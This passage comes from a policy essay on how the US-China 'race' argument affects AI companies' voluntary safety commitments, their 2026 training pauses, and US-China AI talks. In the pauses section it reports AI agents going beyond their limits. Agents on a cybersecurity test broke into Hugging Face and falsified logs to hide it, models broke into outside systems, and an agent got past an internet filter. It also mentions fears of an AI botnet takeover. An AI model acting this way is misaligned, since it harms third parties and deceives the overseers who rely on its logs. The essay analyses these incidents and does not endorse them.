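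The effect also depends on what a rule delays. If the government required a 30-day safety review before a model's release but let training continue, the developer would lose a month of sales but hardly any research time, and Chinese companies would have to wait a month longer to distil the model. The rule would slightly improve America's chances of reaching AGI first, but slightly hurt its market share, which is how Sriram Krishnan measures the race.

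## Voluntary commitments, pauses and talks with Beijing

Companies can also slow down without a law, and several have promised to do so under certain conditions. If the race argument influences companies, the effect should be visible in these promises, because a company that fears losing can withdraw them.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to test their models before release, share information about dangers and protect the weights of unreleased models. They would treat those weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to employees who needed it for their work, and watch for insiders who might leak them. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

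The commitments did not name China. Chinese spies are one obvious reason to guard model weights, and a company that has spent over $100 million on a model also wants to keep it from American competitors. The commitment to guard unreleased weights left each company free to decide which weights to release, so Meta could sign three days after publishing those of its Llama 2 model. Since the companies would probably have guarded their unreleased weights anyway, this commitment is poor evidence of what they would do out of fear of China.

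### Clauses about competitors

In September 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety standards for them. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, Anthropic had widened the exception. It might now lower its safeguards if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent precautions, and that actor could be a US company as well as a foreign government.

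Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

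In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the danger, and announce the change. It must also remain more careful than the other developer.

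Neither OpenAI's clause nor Kaplan's remark mentions China, and the competitor that matters for Anthropic is usually American. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, its lead over OpenAI would be too small to let it stop, and a Chinese promise to stop would not change that. Commercial competition therefore explains the new policy at least as well as the race argument does.

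A Chinese company could more easily trigger OpenAI's clause, because it depends on how careless a capable developer is rather than on who is closest. If Moonshot published the weights of a model that was very good at breaking into computers, users could remove its safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that restricting its own model no longer protected anyone. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, so outsiders could see whether it blamed a Chinese or an American developer.

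### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI had still both stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

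| Company and time | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests with outsiders; riskier training tasks, for several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot |
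| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests |

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). What triggered the September pause is less certain. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the 20 September incident in the table as the trigger, but AP connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the cancelled release.

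OpenAI was stopping work when Trump posted his slogan about winning AI on 21 September, just as the race argument was most prominent, so the argument doesn't prevent every pause. China being behind can't have reassured OpenAI much, because the danger came from OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to stop, since a company whose software attacks another company can expect lawsuits and investigations.

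But most of these pauses were short or partial. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI lost even less because only part of its training stopped. The September pause was a bigger sacrifice, since OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. It would be much stronger evidence against the argument's influence if a company kept its best models idle for half a year while Chinese developers caught up.

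### "The toughest dilemma"

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

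He thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
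2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step let others check Anthropic's work but would not slow it down, and that slowing down always depended on somebody else. The criticism is fair, although the step could still hurt Anthropic, since the evaluators may publish unflattering findings without its editorial control.

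The second step faces an obstacle in American antitrust law even before China is considered. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk violating that law, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver that would let AI companies slow down together. Congress had loosened antitrust rules in 1984, but to help American computer companies keep up with Japan.

China is a partner in the plan's third step and a rival throughout. Amodei urged the government not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he wanted a lead "as large as possible", the phrase Jake Sullivan had used in 2022. Amodei believed these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years if governments and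 companies carried them out well.

Amodei couldn't leave these measures out, because slowing American companies alone could cost them their lead. Suppose they slowed down enough to delay the most dangerous capabilities by a year. If Chinese developers stayed on their present course, seven months behind the Americans' original schedule, they would reach those capabilities five months before the Americans. Amodei would accept a slowdown by democracies only as far as it preserved their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. To gain a full year, he therefore needed a longer lead, Chinese cooperation, or Chinese developers who depended so heavily on copying that they slowed down too.

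He had made the same case in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, where he imagined that the US was two years ahead and could spend six months of that lead on safety. In June 2026 David Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months, which would leave much less time for safety work.

The day after the essay appeared, an interviewer asked Amodei whether the US should slow down if China would not. "This is the toughest dilemma," he replied, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He hoped for a speed limit on AI progress modelled on nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union, but expected it to be very difficult because pulling ahead would bring a military advantage. "I don't know if it's possible, but we should try," he said.

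### Whether the plan contradicts itself

Critics thought Amodei could not ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The Internet Governance Project had already made this objection to a July 2026 letter in which 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Such an effort would need China's cooperation, but Anthropic wanted to deprive China of chips, and the Project found it hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance".

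The Cold War is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, because the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the talks that led to limits on nuclear missiles. Governments negotiate with rivals because those rivals are dangerous, and a government that is losing ground may have more reason to accept a limit. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the Soviet Union already had its missiles. Amodei was asking China to accept a speed limit while it was behind, which would appeal to China only if the limit slowed the Americans more.

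Falcucci objected to Amodei's language, not to the controls, in a letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. Amodei had called China's lead a "grave danger" and China itself "authoritarian". Falcucci cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He acknowledged that the study concerned the public, whereas officials would do the negotiating. Officials have their own information about China and are less likely to change their minds because of an essay.

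Amodei uses the race argument to reject a complete stop to AI development, but not a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still asked for a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its successors by itself. The distinction depends on how much of the lead a stop or a slowdown would use up.

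### Washington's replies

Trump answered on 13 September, comparing critics of AI to "very negative forces" who brought up scenarios that would not happen. He said the US was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. Both men accepted a need for "guardrails", but Johnson warned that losing the country's edge over China would be a national security threat. Two days later, Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more sympathetic and wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create, but he too said America had to stay ahead of China.

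These replies barely address Amodei's proposal. Johnson argued against a moratorium, which Amodei had not requested, and neither he nor Trump said how much American companies could slow down without losing the lead. Altman and Musk had endorsed a slower pace by then, so the president was using the speed version of the race argument against some of the companies it was supposed to protect. This suggests he doesn't merely repeat what the industry tells him, though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg doubted that an industry-wide slowdown was necessary.

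On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. In his speech at the UN that month, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Conversation reports.

Trump and Amodei agreed that China must not catch up, but the administration had not taken all the measures Amodei wanted against China. By mid-September it had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation, and it had refrained from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. NDTV attributes this caution to the risk that Beijing would withhold rare earths. A stronger belief in the race would not have removed China's power to retaliate.

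On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it as a call for steps like the evaluators he had proposed, and said Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators.

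An American company can hire an auditor without falling behind China, so Trump could sign the accord and still argue that the US must move faster than China. A law with the same terms would hardly have slowed the companies down more. Trump's dislike of regulation therefore probably explains the choice of a voluntary accord better than competition with China does, although he has used China to defend the choice.

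### The view from China

Chinese commentators saw less difference between Amodei and Trump than Americans did, because they thought both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American companies had become nervous about fast Chinese progress and that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

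Amodei's words support part of this reading, since he said openly that he wanted to slow China's progress. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes another telecoms observer, Xiang Ligang, who found it contradictory to want cooperation on pacing while restricting China's chips and models. But a desire to contain China can't explain the evaluators, who would inspect Anthropic and do nothing to China. Ma was also wrong that no company would slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some training the month before, though neither had offered to give up its position.

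None of the experts quoted by Global Times and Sputnik, which are Chinese and Russian state media, suggested that China might slow down too. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded in much the same terms, warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". These people could hardly say anything else, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think in private.

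Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave a less official view in a blog post described in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he predicted that AI would do his job as well as he could within a year. He wrote that he kept working because other companies would build the models and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

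Liu and Kaplan both concluded that stopping alone was pointless, and both reasoned from competition between companies rather than countries. Liu's distrust of Anthropic is a further obstacle, since he would have little reason to believe that an American company asking everyone to slow down meant to share the benefits later.

### The dialogue with Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in 2024, and later that year Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more came of the talks until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

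The first round took place in the United States in September. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (udn). The two men were also negotiating over tariffs, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of their trade consultations.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments would also set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing listed the dialogue in an eight-point consensus alongside a $30 billion tariff reduction. The Chinese foreign ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" but said it respected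 the American wording.

A channel needs both governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, then agree with the other on how serious an event must be before it sends a warning. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

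On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would go further than a hotline, because better tests could prevent incidents. The exchange might also show each side what the other's models can do. That would reduce some mistaken fears, but some of the formal models predict that it could make a close race more dangerous.

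Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". The rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same day, so the two governments could evidently reach an understanding on AI while one was tightening its controls on the other.

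It is unclear how firm the understanding is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's quoted remark is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

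### Whether the race argument prevents cooperation

The race argument has not made cooperation with China impossible, though its critics often warn that it does. Officials who talk constantly about beating China agreed with Beijing on a hotline and a dialogue. Bessent even cited the American lead as a reason to talk, because he thought China would not have negotiated without it.

The argument might still limit what the two sides can agree on. Everything they have discussed so far would let both continue at full speed. A hotline would not delay either side's training runs, and keeping models from terrorists helps both governments. The speed limit that Amodei wanted would be much harder to agree on, and Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results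 might be close to the most that US–China relations could support, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

McGuire's explanation is about the competition itself, which would limit the talks even if American politicians never mentioned a race. Another obstacle is that there is no agreed way to verify how fast a rival is training its models. The governments also disagree about where to make rules. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump rejects rules of that kind.

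The talks may also be at an early stage. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles, and they did a great deal of arms racing in between. Modest talks in 2026 don't show that stronger limits will follow, but they don't rule them out either.

The September summit extended the tariff truce by two months beyond 10 November, and on each side the same people lead the trade talks and the AI dialogue. If the dialogue ends when the truce does, while American politicians talk about the race exactly as before, the trade negotiations probably made the dialogue possible. If the dialogue survives and technical experts find a reliable way to check training runs, but Washington still refuses any limit because China might win, the race argument will be a much more likely explanation for the refusal.
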